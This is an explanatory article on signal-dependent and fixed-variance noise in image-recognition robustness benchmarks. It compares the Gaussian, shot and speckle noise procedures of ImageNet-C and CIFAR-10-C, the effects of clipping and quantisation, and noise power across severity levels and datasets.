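# Signal-dependent and fixed-variance noise in tests of image recognition

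## Image noise and how it can depend on brightness

Image noise is random variation in an image's pixel values that does not come from the scene. Two photographs of the same still object, taken with the same camera and settings, differ slightly at almost every pixel. Part of the difference comes from the light, which reaches the sensor as separate photons at random moments, and part comes from the camera's electronics. In image recognition, a computer model assigns a label such as "dog" or "bus" to a picture. Noise matters for this task because a model that labels clean pictures well can fail on noisy copies that people still recognise easily.

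Researchers measure this weakness by adding artificial noise to test pictures and counting how many the model still labels correctly. Some tests use fixed-variance Gaussian noise, which has the same spread at every pixel, regardless of brightness. Others use signal-dependent noise, whose spread at each pixel depends on that pixel's original brightness. The spread usually increases with brightness, roughly as it does in camera noise.

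Much of the evidence comes from corruption benchmarks. A corruption benchmark is a standard set of test images damaged in everyday ways, such as by noise, blur or heavy file compression, together with a rule for scoring models on them. Each kind of damage is applied at several preset strengths, called severity levels, usually numbered 1 to 5. A random number generator produces the noise without using any information about the model under test, and the same recipe is used for every model. A search for worst-case perturbations instead uses information about one particular model, often how quickly its output changes with each pixel, to find a small alteration that makes that model fail. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. A corruption benchmark estimates how often a model fails under ordinary disturbance, while a worst-case search tests whether any failure exists within a set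 limit, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

### Pixel values and the measurement of noise

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Ordinary files store whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and dividing by 255 gives pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. If x is the clean value of a pixel and z is its noisy value, the noise is z − x. The physics is simplest for linear values, which are proportional to the light that reached the sensor. A camera applies a tone curve before it saves an ordinary picture file, and this changes the relation between noise and brightness.

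If a camera photographed the same scene thousands of times, the values at a single pixel would scatter around their mean. The variance is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the pixel values. When independent sources of noise act on one pixel, their variances add, so sources with σ of 3 and 4 combine to give √(3² + 4²) = 5, not 7.

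The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean divided by σ. A pixel with a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.05 has an SNR of 10. Engineers often express the ratio in decibels, as 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so an SNR of 10 is 20 dB and an SNR of 100 is 40 dB.

Most of the noise in these tests follows one of two probability distributions, the Gaussian or the Poisson. The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is a bell curve whose mean and variance can change independently. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation (σ) of the mean and about 95% within two. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, so it covers only whole numbers from 0 up. Its single parameter is the expected count N, and the probability of counting k events is N^k · e^(−N) / k!.

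The standard argument for Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) point out in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise* that the theorem supports the bell shape but gives no reason to expect equal variance at every pixel or independent errors at neighbouring pixels.

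### Why photon counts scatter

Even a perfectly steady lamp delivers its photons irregularly. The resulting variance in the photon count can be derived by dividing an exposure into n slots so short that each holds at most one photon, with probability p and independently of the others. The expected count is N = n·p. Each slot contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and because the slots are independent, the variances add up to n·p(1 − p), which is N(1 − p). As the slots get shorter, n grows and p shrinks while N stays the same. The factor 1 − p approaches 1, so the variance approaches N, and the distribution of the count approaches the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

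A sensor converts only a fraction of the photons that reach it into electrons. If each photon has the same independent chance of conversion, the electron count also follows a Poisson distribution, with a smaller mean. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, accordingly sets the variance of the electron count equal to its mean for all types of camera. This random variation in the count is called shot noise, or Poisson noise. Better electronics cannot remove it because it originates in the light. A photographer can reduce it relative to the signal only by collecting more light or averaging several exposures.

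A highlight that collects 10,000 photons on average has a variance of 10,000 and therefore a σ of 100. A shadow that collects 100 photons on average has a σ of 10. The highlight is ten times noisier in absolute terms, but its scatter is 1% of the signal, compared with 10% in the shadow. The SNR is therefore 100 in the highlight and 10 in the shadow. In general, an expected count of N gives an SNR of N/√N, or √N. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a draft textbook chapter, uses this example to explain why dark areas look noisier in photographs, since viewers notice noise relative to the brightness around it. The chapter also illustrates the effect with a burst of 50 photographs of one static scene at a high sensitivity setting. Both the variance across the burst and the SNR were largest in the bright regions.

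When the expected count is one photon, the SNR is 1, and at lower counts the noise exceeds the signal. Azzari and colleagues associate such conditions with astronomy, fluorescence microscopy and low-dose medical imaging, and call them infrequent in consumer photography.

As the expected count grows, the Poisson distribution approaches a Gaussian whose variance equals its mean. This follows from the central limit theorem, because a large Poisson count behaves like the sum of many small independent ones. Azzari and colleagues judge the match relatively good at an expected count of only 5. Over most of an ordinary image, shot noise and fixed-variance Gaussian noise therefore have nearly the same bell shape at any one pixel, and they differ mainly in how the width of the bell changes from pixel to pixel. The difference in shape matters only in very dark pixels. A pixel with an expected count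 of 2 records no photons in about 13.5% of exposures, and a count can never be negative, whereas a Gaussian extends below zero.

### Three variance functions

A variance function gives the noise variance for each clean pixel value. For fixed-variance Gaussian noise, this function is a constant, σ².

For shot noise, the graph of variance against clean pixel value is a sloping line through the origin. Let c, the peak count, be the expected count at a fully white pixel, so that a pixel with clean value x has an expected count of c·x. Dividing the observed count by c returns it to the 0-to-1 scale, with mean x and variance c·x/c², or x/c. A smaller peak count therefore means stronger noise. The standard deviation is √(x/c), so it grows as the square root of the clean value, which is called square-root scaling.

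The variance of speckle noise is k·x², where x is the clean pixel value and k is a constant, so its standard deviation is proportional to x. Adding this noise is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by a random number with mean 1 and variance k, and Azzari and colleagues call this case multiplicative. *Photon Transfer Noise Sources*, a chapter on sensor measurement, notes that small differences in sensitivity between a camera's pixels also cause errors that grow in proportion to the signal. However, those errors form the same pattern in every exposure, while a benchmark draws new speckle for each image.

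The table compares the three functions at a dark, a medium and a white pixel. The constants are arbitrary, except that they give all three kinds of noise the same standard deviation at white.

| Noise | Variance | σ at x = 0.04 | σ at x = 0.25 | σ at x = 1 | SNR at x = 0.04 | SNR at x = 0.25 | SNR at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-variance Gaussian | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
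| Shot (c = 100) | x/100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Speckle | 0.01·x² | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Fixed-variance noise almost hides the dark pixel, because the noise there is two and a half times the signal. With shot noise, the SNR is also lowest in dark areas, but it falls more slowly as brightness decreases. With speckle, the SNR is the same at every brightness.

A single formula can cover all three cases. Brainard and Harding, in *Image Noise*, plotted variance against mean level for a real image and fitted V = k₁ + k₂·M^p, where M is the mean. The formula gives a straight line when p = 1, speckle when p = 2, and constant noise when k₂ = 0. Their data followed neither a horizontal line nor the line through the origin with a slope of exactly 1 that an unscaled Poisson count would produce. The lack of a unit slope is weak evidence against shot noise, because amplifying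 the signal by a gain of g multiplies the mean by g and the variance by g², which changes the slope. The full formula fitted well, though it had three adjustable parameters.

A variance function does not specify whether errors at neighbouring pixels are related. Benchmark noise is normally independent from pixel to pixel. Azzari and colleagues show that this independence is enough to make the expected frequency spectrum of the noise flat, with equal strength in coarse and fine patterns, even if the variance changes across the image. The height of the spectrum depends only on the sum of the variances over the image, so before any clipping, shot noise and fixed-variance noise with the same total variance have the same expected spectrum. They differ in how the noise variance is distributed across the image. Real sensors depart somewhat from independence, since charge in one element can influence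 its neighbours.

### The sensor model

Shot noise alone would leave a perfectly black pixel free of noise, and real cameras do not behave that way. The circuits that read out and amplify the charge add read noise, which is roughly independent of the amount of light. Heat releases further electrons in the sensor. Their number is itself a Poisson count, but it depends on temperature and exposure time and not on the scene. Rounding to whole digital levels adds a little more, with a variance of one-twelfth of a squared step according to EMVA. Since the variances of independent sources add, all these contributions combine into one constant b, and the total is

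variance = a·x + b.

In the Poisson-Gaussian model, noise variance is a linear function of brightness. The slope a represents shot noise and equals 1/c when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The intercept b represents the noise that remains when no light reaches the sensor.

The constant term b makes up most of the variance in dim light, until x reaches b/a and a·x becomes larger. For example, a sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons has a read-noise variance of 25. At 10,000 electrons the total variance is 10,025, and the SNR is 99.9 instead of the 100 that shot noise alone would allow. Read noise lowers the SNR from 10 to 8.9 at 100 electrons, and from 2 to about 0.7 at 4 electrons, where it accounts for most of the variance. Doubling the light doubles the SNR in the dim range but raises it by a factor of only about 1.4 in the bright range, which EMVA describes as a bend in the SNR curve.

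The dim range can be small. Azzari and colleagues took 30 raw images of one scene, two bananas against a dark background, with a phone sensor of the type used in the Samsung Galaxy S8. From one of those images they estimated a as 0.004315 and b as 0.00005814. The two terms are then equal at x ≈ 0.013, so shot noise contributes more than half of the variance at every pixel brighter than about 1.3% of white. The slope a corresponds to a peak count of about 232 electrons, and σ rises from 0.008 at black to 0.066 at white. In the middle of the range, the formula closely matches the variance measured across all 30 images. Both are 0.0014 at a mean of 0.3, and at 0.7 the formula gives 0.0031 against a measured 0.0029.

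The formula no longer matches the measurements near white. At a mean of 0.95 it gives a variance of 0.0042, but the measured variance was only 0.0024. The difference is due to clipping. A camera records any value above white as white and any value below black as black, which cuts off one side of the scatter. Azzari and colleagues calculate this effect with formulas from a 2008 paper by Foi and colleagues. Clipping also shifts the mean, making clipped shadows too bright and clipped highlights too dark. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range* gives the example of a nearly black pixel that was exactly zero in about 44% of the frames in its burst, so averaging the frames made the pixel too bright.

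More recent calibration work supports a linear relation between brightness and noise variance. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, photographed a blank, evenly lit board at many exposure times and compared the mean and variance of small tiles. To avoid clipping, they first discarded every photograph whose mean value was within 0.02 of black or white. For the main camera of an iPhone 11 Pro at a high sensitivity setting, the line fitted with an R² of 0.9995, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also found that the phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw files, so textured scenes at the same settings contained noise that was missing from pictures of the board. The slope can therefore be too low even when the line fits almost perfectly, which makes the linear form better established than any one camera's coefficients.

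The model is also used outside calibration. In *MERIT*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use it to train a system that converts raw images from one camera's characteristics to another's, with a penalty when the variance at a given brightness differs from the target camera's.

*Schott noise; Shot noise*, an encyclopedia entry on photon noise, describes signal-independent Gaussian noise as a widespread approximation in computer vision, even though photon noise is the dominant source except in low light. Bhatt and Kaiser reject the approximation as unrealistic for digital sensors. Their objection matters most when the goal is to imitate a camera. A robustness test can have a different goal, such as measuring how much random disturbance of any kind a model tolerates. A constant variance has an advantage in such a test because a single number describes it completely.

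## How benchmarks generate the noise

Many robustness tests take their noise from ImageNet-C, a corruption benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three of the 15 are noise: fixed-variance Gaussian noise, shot noise, and impulse noise, which sets scattered colour values to their minimum or maximum. Speckle noise is an extra corruption. They also released versions with smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The stable-datasets software guide *cifar10 c* lists all four kinds of noise among CIFAR-10-C's 19 corruptions.

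Hendrycks and Dietterich write that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, where read noise dominates in the sensor model. But ImageNet-C applies Gaussian and shot noise to separate copies of an image, whereas a sensor combines them in one image.

### The three procedures

The formulas and constants below come from YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted copy of the original ImageNet-C code. Its developers say they allowed other image sizes, removed one function and rewrote the motion blur. These changes don't affect the noise formulas.

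Each function first divides the stored pixel values by 255 to obtain the clean value x. It then applies one of these formulas:

- Gaussian noise: clip(x + N(0, σ²))
- Shot noise: clip(Poisson(c·x)/c)
- Speckle noise: clip(x + x·N(0, s²))

Here N(0, σ²) is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and Poisson(c·x) is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean c·x. The function then clips the result to the range 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 255 to return to the usual 0 to 255 scale.

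A pixel stored as 128 has an x of about 0.502. At the strongest full-size settings, Gaussian noise has σ = 0.38, and a draw of +0.25 would raise the stored value to 192. Shot noise has c = 3, so the expected count is about 1.5. A count of 2, divided by 3, would give 0.667, or a stored value of 170. Speckle noise has s = 0.6, and a draw of −0.4 would remove 40% of the pixel's brightness, leaving a stored value of 77.

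The shot-noise function replaces the pixel value x rather than adding noise to it. It uses x to set the expected count, and the new pixel value is the observed count divided by c.

All three functions draw noise separately for each of a pixel's three colour values. Red may rise at a pixel where green falls, so coloured specks appear on a grey wall.

Other libraries use the same construction with a different parameter. To generate shot noise, NVIDIA draws a Poisson count with mean input/factor and multiplies it by the factor. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the factor equals 255/c, so NVIDIA's default of 20 corresponds to a peak count of 12.75, close to level 3 of ImageNet-C. Albumentations' *ShotNoise* converts the image to linear values, draws the counts there and converts back, whereas ImageNet-C draws them directly from display values.

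Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, strongly recommend testing on these files instead of generating new noise, so that everyone evaluates the same images.

Some researchers still generate their own noisy images. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) did so in *ConwayNet* because no existing release offered a range from clean images to pure noise on every dataset they used. They scaled each image to the range 0 to 1, added the noise, clipped the result and rounded it to 8 bits. They used nine noise levels, the first five of which match the benchmark's. They report that this procedure gave the same results as the released CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C files. They rescaled the pixel values for the model only after adding the noise. Adding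 noise with σ = 0.1 after a rescaling that doubles the range of values would give it half the intended strength.

### Strength at each level

The table gives the constants for full-size and 32-pixel images. Full-size images normally measure 224 × 224 pixels, the input size for PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*. The last three columns show the standard deviation of shot noise before clipping, √(x/c), for a dark, a medium and a white pixel.

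| Images | Level | Gaussian σ | Speckle s | Peak count c | Shot σ at x = 0.1 | Shot σ at x = 0.5 | Shot σ at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size | 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| Full-size | 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| Full-size | 3 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 12 | 0.091 | 0.204 | 0.289 |
| Full-size | 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.141 | 0.316 | 0.447 |
| Full-size | 5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.183 | 0.408 | 0.577 |
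| 32-pixel | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 32-pixel | 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 32-pixel | 3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 32-pixel | 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 75 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 32-pixel | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

At any one level, the standard deviation of shot noise is about 3.2 times as large at a white pixel as at a pixel with x = 0.1. It is larger than that of Gaussian noise at the white pixel and smaller at the darker one, so which noise is stronger over a whole picture depends on the picture's brightness.

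The strength of the noise at a given level depends on image size. For all three kinds of noise, level 5 for 32-pixel images is no stronger than level 2 for full-size images. The range is also narrower for 32-pixel images. Between levels 1 and 5, the variance of their shot noise grows tenfold, compared with twentyfold for full-size images. The settings for 64-pixel images lie between the two, with σ rising from 0.04 to 0.18 and c falling from 250 to 15. A likely reason for the weaker noise is that small images have fewer pixels from which to recognise an object.

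The phone sensor that Azzari and colleagues measured had a peak count of about 232. The closest setting in the table is level 2 for 32-pixel images. For full-size images, level 1 corresponds to roughly a quarter of the sensor's peak count, and level 5 to about 1/77. The comparison is rough because the sensor figure applies to linear values and the benchmark works on display values.

### Clipping at black and white

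None of these procedures changes a pixel's average value before clipping, but clipping shifts the average for pixels near black or white. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation after clipping at full-size level 5, calculated from the formulas without the final rounding and JPEG compression.

| Clean value x | Shot: mean | Shot: σ | Gaussian: mean | Gaussian: σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
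| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

A black pixel has an expected count of zero, so shot noise always leaves it black. Gaussian noise pushes it below zero half the time, and clipping sets those values to zero. The positive values remain, so the pixel's mean rises to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.38 this is 0.15, a visible dark grey. Clipping likewise lowers the mean of a white pixel to 0.85.

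At a white pixel with c = 3, the count is 0 in 5.0% of draws, 1 in 14.9%, 2 in 22.4% and at least 3 in 57.7%. Clipping turns every count above 3 into white. The average result is therefore (0.149 × 1 + 0.224 × 2 + 0.577 × 3)/3 = 0.78, a loss of 0.22 from white's original value of 1. For any whole-number c, the average loss at white equals the probability of counting exactly c events. At level 1, where c = 60, this loss is about 0.05.

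Gaussian noise brightens the shadows and darkens the highlights on average, reducing the average difference between black and white from 1 to 0.70, somewhat as haze does. Shot noise darkens the highlights but leaves black unchanged, reducing the difference to 0.78. Averaging many noisy copies of a picture would remove the random scatter but not these shifts in brightness.

Clipping also makes the labels "fixed-variance" and "signal-dependent" less accurate at high severity, because they describe the noise before it is clipped. The clipped Gaussian noise is strongest in the mid-tones and has little more than half its nominal σ at black and white. The clipped shot noise no longer follows square-root scaling over the full brightness range, since its σ is smaller at white than at mid-grey.

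Speckle resembles shot noise at the two extremes, leaving black unchanged and lowering white to a mean of 0.77 at level 5. At that level it also turns about 5% of nonblack colour values black, whatever their brightness, because a draw below −1 makes the result negative and negative results are set to 0.

### Four values per colour channel

A Poisson count is a whole number, so after division by c and clipping, each colour value has c + 1 possible outcomes. With c = 3 these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, stored as 0, 85, 170 and 255. A pixel then has 4³ = 64 possible colours, compared with about 16.8 million in an ordinary file. There are 216 possible colours at level 4 and 2,197 at level 3.

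Strong shot noise quantises the image as well as scattering its values. At level 5, a mid-grey colour value becomes 0 in 22% of draws, 85 in 33%, 170 in 25% and 255 in 19%. Gaussian noise can produce all 256 stored values at any level.

Ordinary rounding to four levels moves every brightness to its nearest level, which breaks a smooth sky into flat bands. Shot noise instead assigns each pixel a level at random, with probabilities that depend on its clean value. A gradual change in brightness therefore becomes a gradual change in the mix of dark and light specks, and a viewer or a model can partly recover it by averaging neighbouring pixels.

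JPEG compression slightly blurs the four values, so the stored ImageNet-C files can also contain values between them. Small images hardly show the restriction to a few values. With c = 50, a colour value has 51 possible outcomes, and with c = 500, the steps between counts are finer than the 256 levels of the file format.

### The Gaussian approximation to shot noise

Because a large Poisson count is nearly Gaussian, a simpler formula can stand in for the shot-noise procedure:

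x + √(x/c)·N(0, 1)

The formula replaces Poisson(c·x) with a Gaussian draw of the same mean and variance, then divides by c. The noise is therefore still signal-dependent and differs from shot noise only in the shape of its distribution at each pixel.

The Gaussian form separates the strength of the noise from the random draw, which is one reason to prefer it. Kaneko and Harada (2019), in *Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this separation to train an image generator on noisy pictures. Their system learns a σ for each pixel and multiplies it by a standard Gaussian draw, so training can adjust the strength smoothly. They note that the method requires a differentiable noise distribution. A Poisson count does not meet this requirement directly, because it jumps from one whole number to the next.

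The accuracy of the approximation depends on the expected count N = c·x. A Gaussian draw more than √N standard deviations below its mean is negative, so clipping makes it black. A Poisson count is zero, and so also black, with probability e^(−N). The table compares the resulting shares of black values.

| Expected count N | Black under Poisson | Black under the Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
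| 0.3 | 74% | 29% |
| 1 | 37% | 16% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.08% |

The first row describes a dark pixel with x = 0.1 at full-size level 5. True shot noise turns it black about three times in four and occasionally makes it much brighter. The approximation produces a spread of dark greys, and clipping raises their mean to 0.13, while the mean under true shot noise stays at 0.10. For a white pixel at the same level, the clipped means agree at 0.78, but the approximation still gives a continuous range of values instead of the quantised values of true shot noise.

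Azzari and colleagues' standard for the approximation is an expected count of at least 5. No pixel meets it at full-size level 5, where even white has an expected count of 3, and only pure white meets it at level 4. Pixels brighter than about 0.42 meet it at level 3, as do those brighter than 0.08 at level 1. In CIFAR-10-C, pixels brighter than 0.1 meet the standard even at level 5, so using the approximation changes little outside deep shadows. At the upper full-size levels, using it produces a noticeably different corruption.

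### Digits on a black background

Photographs contain a range of brightnesses, so both kinds of noise affect most of the image. The two are harder to compare on MNIST, a set of small images of white handwritten digits on black. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images, including a modified version of ImageNet-C's shot noise. They note that MNIST pixel values are mostly near 0 and 1.

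Shot noise leaves every fully black background pixel unchanged, whatever the peak count. It alters only the digit, dimming its strokes and, at small counts, leaving holes in them. Any pixel above zero must have belonged to the digit or its soft edge, so the boundary between digit and background stays partly visible. Gaussian noise affects the whole image and brightens half of the background pixels.

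Suppose a simple rule counts a pixel as part of the digit if its value exceeds 0.5. At the full-size level 5 settings of ImageNet-C, the rule misclassifies about 9% of the black pixels and 9% of the white ones under Gaussian noise (σ = 0.38). Under shot noise (c = 3), it misclassifies about 20% of the white pixels and none of the black ones. Since the background contains far more pixels than the strokes, Gaussian noise causes more errors in total and scatters false specks across the background. If the picture were inverted to show a black digit on white paper, shot noise would leave the digit clean and fill the paper with specks.

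In Mu and Gilmer's test, a simple neural network labelled 99.22% of clean digits correctly and 98.26% of those with shot noise, the smallest loss among the 15 corruptions. The loss may be small because shot noise leaves the black background clean. The noise may also have been weak, but this is hard to judge because they chose one severity for each corruption and do not state the peak count.

In a real camera, read noise would disturb the black background too. Adding weak Gaussian noise after the Poisson step would simulate this. Kaneko and Harada test 16 noise settings, including Poisson-Gaussian mixtures with either weak or strong Gaussian noise.

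### Poisson noise with a constant rate

The name "Poisson noise" does not guarantee that the noise depends on the image. A program can also draw a count Y from a Poisson distribution with the same rate λ at every pixel and add it:

z = x + Y, with Y drawn from Poisson(λ)

Here the expected count does not depend on x, so the noise has the same variance, λ, at every pixel. It also brightens every pixel by λ on average, and its distribution is slightly lopsided, but at large λ it comes close to Gaussian noise with fixed variance.

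Suppose two pixels have values of 10 and 200 on a scale where each count adds one unit. Constant-rate noise with λ = 5.5 raises each value by 5.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Shot noise leaves the averages unchanged and gives standard deviations of 3.2 and 14.1. A constant rate suits the electrons released by heat in a sensor, but not the light from the scene.

Barbato, Napoletano and colleagues (2022) describe noise of this form in a study of hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths instead of three colours. They tested a method for dividing such images into regions. They define the noisy image as the clean image plus noise, and for the Poisson case they set the expected value of the noise to 5.5 in all experiments. They introduce it as a model of signal-dependent photon noise, but as written the noise does not depend on the image. They conclude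 that their method is robust to Poisson noise, but under this formula the finding concerns noise with the same variance at every pixel. The size of that noise relative to the image depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the formula does not specify. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.3, which would obscure an image with values from 0 to 1 but would hardly matter if the values ran into the thousands.

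*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) is less clear about whether its Poisson noise depends on the image. It tests models that answer written questions about pictures. Its appendix defines both Gaussian and Poisson noise as a random value added to the pixel, with a Poisson parameter λ that has no link to the pixel's brightness. Taken literally, this is constant-rate noise. But Ishmam and colleagues also write that they based their corruption functions and severity settings on ImageNet-C and on imgaug, an image-processing library, so their program may use the image-dependent version. In their tests, shot (Poisson) noise reduced accuracy by 24% of its clean value, compared with 13% for Gaussian noise. The gap could come from a different formula or a stronger severity setting.

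The code can show which kind of noise a benchmark uses. The ImageNet-C procedure passes the scaled clean pixel value, c·x, to the Poisson generator. The constant-rate version passes only λ and adds the image afterwards. Running the function on an entirely black picture also distinguishes them, since shot noise leaves the picture unchanged and constant-rate noise fills it with specks.

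## When two kinds of noise are equally strong

Severity levels rank strength only within one kind of noise. Level 3 shot noise is stronger than level 2 shot noise, but it isn't necessarily as strong as level 3 Gaussian noise. The code that YAMLE adapts from ImageNet-C lists the Gaussian σ and the shot-noise peak count c separately, with no formula connecting them.

A difference in strength matters when a model does better on one kind of noise than on the other. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods that steer a model by changing its internal representation of an image, tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on ImageNet-C images. Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity level 3, but shot noise did so only from level 4. CLIP may tolerate noise better when the noise depends on brightness, or the shot noise at level 3 may have been weaker than the Gaussian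 noise. The benchmark's constants and the average brightness of its images are enough for a first check of whether it was weaker.

### The brightness at which the variances match

Before clipping, the variance of shot noise, x/c, equals the Gaussian variance, σ², when

x = σ²c.

Gaussian noise and shot noise have equal variance at a brightness of σ²c. Gaussian noise has the larger variance below this brightness, and shot noise above it. At full-size level 3, where σ = 0.18 and c = 12, the variances are equal at 0.0324 × 12 = 0.39, or a stored value of 99 out of 255. This brightness stays between 0.34 and 0.43 at all five full-size levels, somewhat darker than mid-grey.

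The crossing is much higher for 32-pixel images. At level 2 it is 0.90, so shot noise has the larger variance only in nearly white pixels. It falls to 0.50 at level 5.

### Noise power over a whole dataset

Noise power is the variance averaged over all pixels. For Gaussian noise it is σ² whatever the picture shows. For shot noise, the average of x/c over all colour values is

noise power = mean(x)/c.

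Before clipping, an image's average shot-noise power depends only on its mean brightness, because the variance at each pixel is a linear function of the pixel's brightness x. A flat grey card and a chessboard with the same mean therefore receive the same shot-noise power. Dividing that power by the Gaussian variance σ² gives the ratio of shot-noise to Gaussian-noise power, mean(x)/(σ²c), which is the mean brightness divided by the brightness at which the two variances are equal.

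The table shows the results of these formulas for ImageNet-C (mean brightness 0.449) and CIFAR-10-C (mean brightness 0.473). The figures are calculated from the constants, not measured on the released files.

| Benchmark | Level | Equal-variance brightness | Gaussian power | Shot power | Shot ÷ Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 1 | 0.38 | 0.0064 | 0.0075 | 1.17 |
| ImageNet-C | 2 | 0.36 | 0.0144 | 0.0180 | 1.25 |
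| ImageNet-C | 3 | 0.39 | 0.0324 | 0.0374 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet-C | 4 | 0.34 | 0.0676 | 0.0898 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 0.43 | 0.1444 | 0.1497 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 2 | 0.90 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 3 | 0.64 | 0.0064 | 0.0047 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 4 | 0.61 | 0.0081 | 0.0063 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 5 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |

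In ImageNet-C, shot noise has 4% to 33% more power than Gaussian noise at the same level. This difference is modest because Gaussian power more than doubles from each level to the next. In CIFAR-10-C, shot noise has less power than Gaussian noise at the same level, and the gap can be as much as a full level. Shot noise at level 4 has almost the same power as Gaussian noise at level 3.

The ImageNet mean comes from the documentation for the PyTorch software library, *Models and pre-trained weights*, which lists 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue. PyTorch's developers computed these values from a subset of the training images, resized and cropped to 224 pixels, and no longer know which subset they used. ImageNet-C uses the validation images, whose mean may differ slightly. A true mean of 0.433 would erase the 4% excess at level 5. At the other levels, the order would change only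 if the mean were below 0.39.

*Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) lists channel means of 0.491, 0.482 and 0.447 for CIFAR-10. A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face recalculated them from the training images and found the same values to within rounding.

These calculations make it unlikely that the CLIP result arose because the shot noise was weaker than the Gaussian noise. At level 3, shot noise has about 15% more power than Gaussian noise on an average ImageNet picture. It would have less only if the pictures in the CLIP test had a mean brightness below 0.39. However, the calculations leave out clipping, and *SwordBench* reports when the damage became visible, which is a coarse measure.

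Speckle power depends on contrast as well as mean brightness. Its variance is s²x², so its power is s² times the mean of x², and that mean equals the squared mean brightness plus the variance of the clean pixel values. With the standard deviations that the Hugging Face user calculated, the mean of x² in CIFAR-10 is about 0.29. Speckle then has 0.65 to 0.91 times the Gaussian power at levels 1 to 4, but 1.15 times at level 5. A model equally sensitive to both kinds of noise could therefore seem to handle speckle better at levels 1 to 4 and worse at level 5.

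### Darker datasets receive weaker shot noise

Running the same code on a darker set of pictures reduces shot-noise power in proportion to the mean brightness but leaves Gaussian power unchanged. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) lists channel means that average 0.325 for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, and a mean of 0.131 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. PyTorch's channel means for Kinetics-400, a collection of video clips, average 0.401.

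The next table shows what the standard constants would produce on each dataset. The ranges cover the five severity levels, again before clipping.

| Dataset | Mean brightness | Constants | Shot power ÷ Gaussian power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.449 | Full-size | 1.04 to 1.33 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.401 | Full-size | 0.93 to 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.473 | 32-pixel | 0.53 to 0.95 |
| GTSRB | 0.325 | 32-pixel | 0.36 to 0.65 |
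| MNIST | 0.131 | 32-pixel | 0.15 to 0.26 |

Suppose shot noise and Gaussian noise of equal power reduce a traffic-sign model's accuracy by the same amount. With the 32-pixel constants, the model would still score better on shot noise at every level, because the shot noise would have at most 65% of the Gaussian power. The difference in scores would show only that weaker noise does less damage, but a reader might conclude that the model tolerates brightness-dependent noise especially well. Inverting the MNIST digits to black on white would multiply the shot-noise power by 6.6 and leave the Gaussian power unchanged.

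The same effect occurs between colour channels. In ImageNet, the average red value is about 19% higher than the average blue value, so shot noise has about 19% more power in red than in blue, while Gaussian noise has equal power in every channel.

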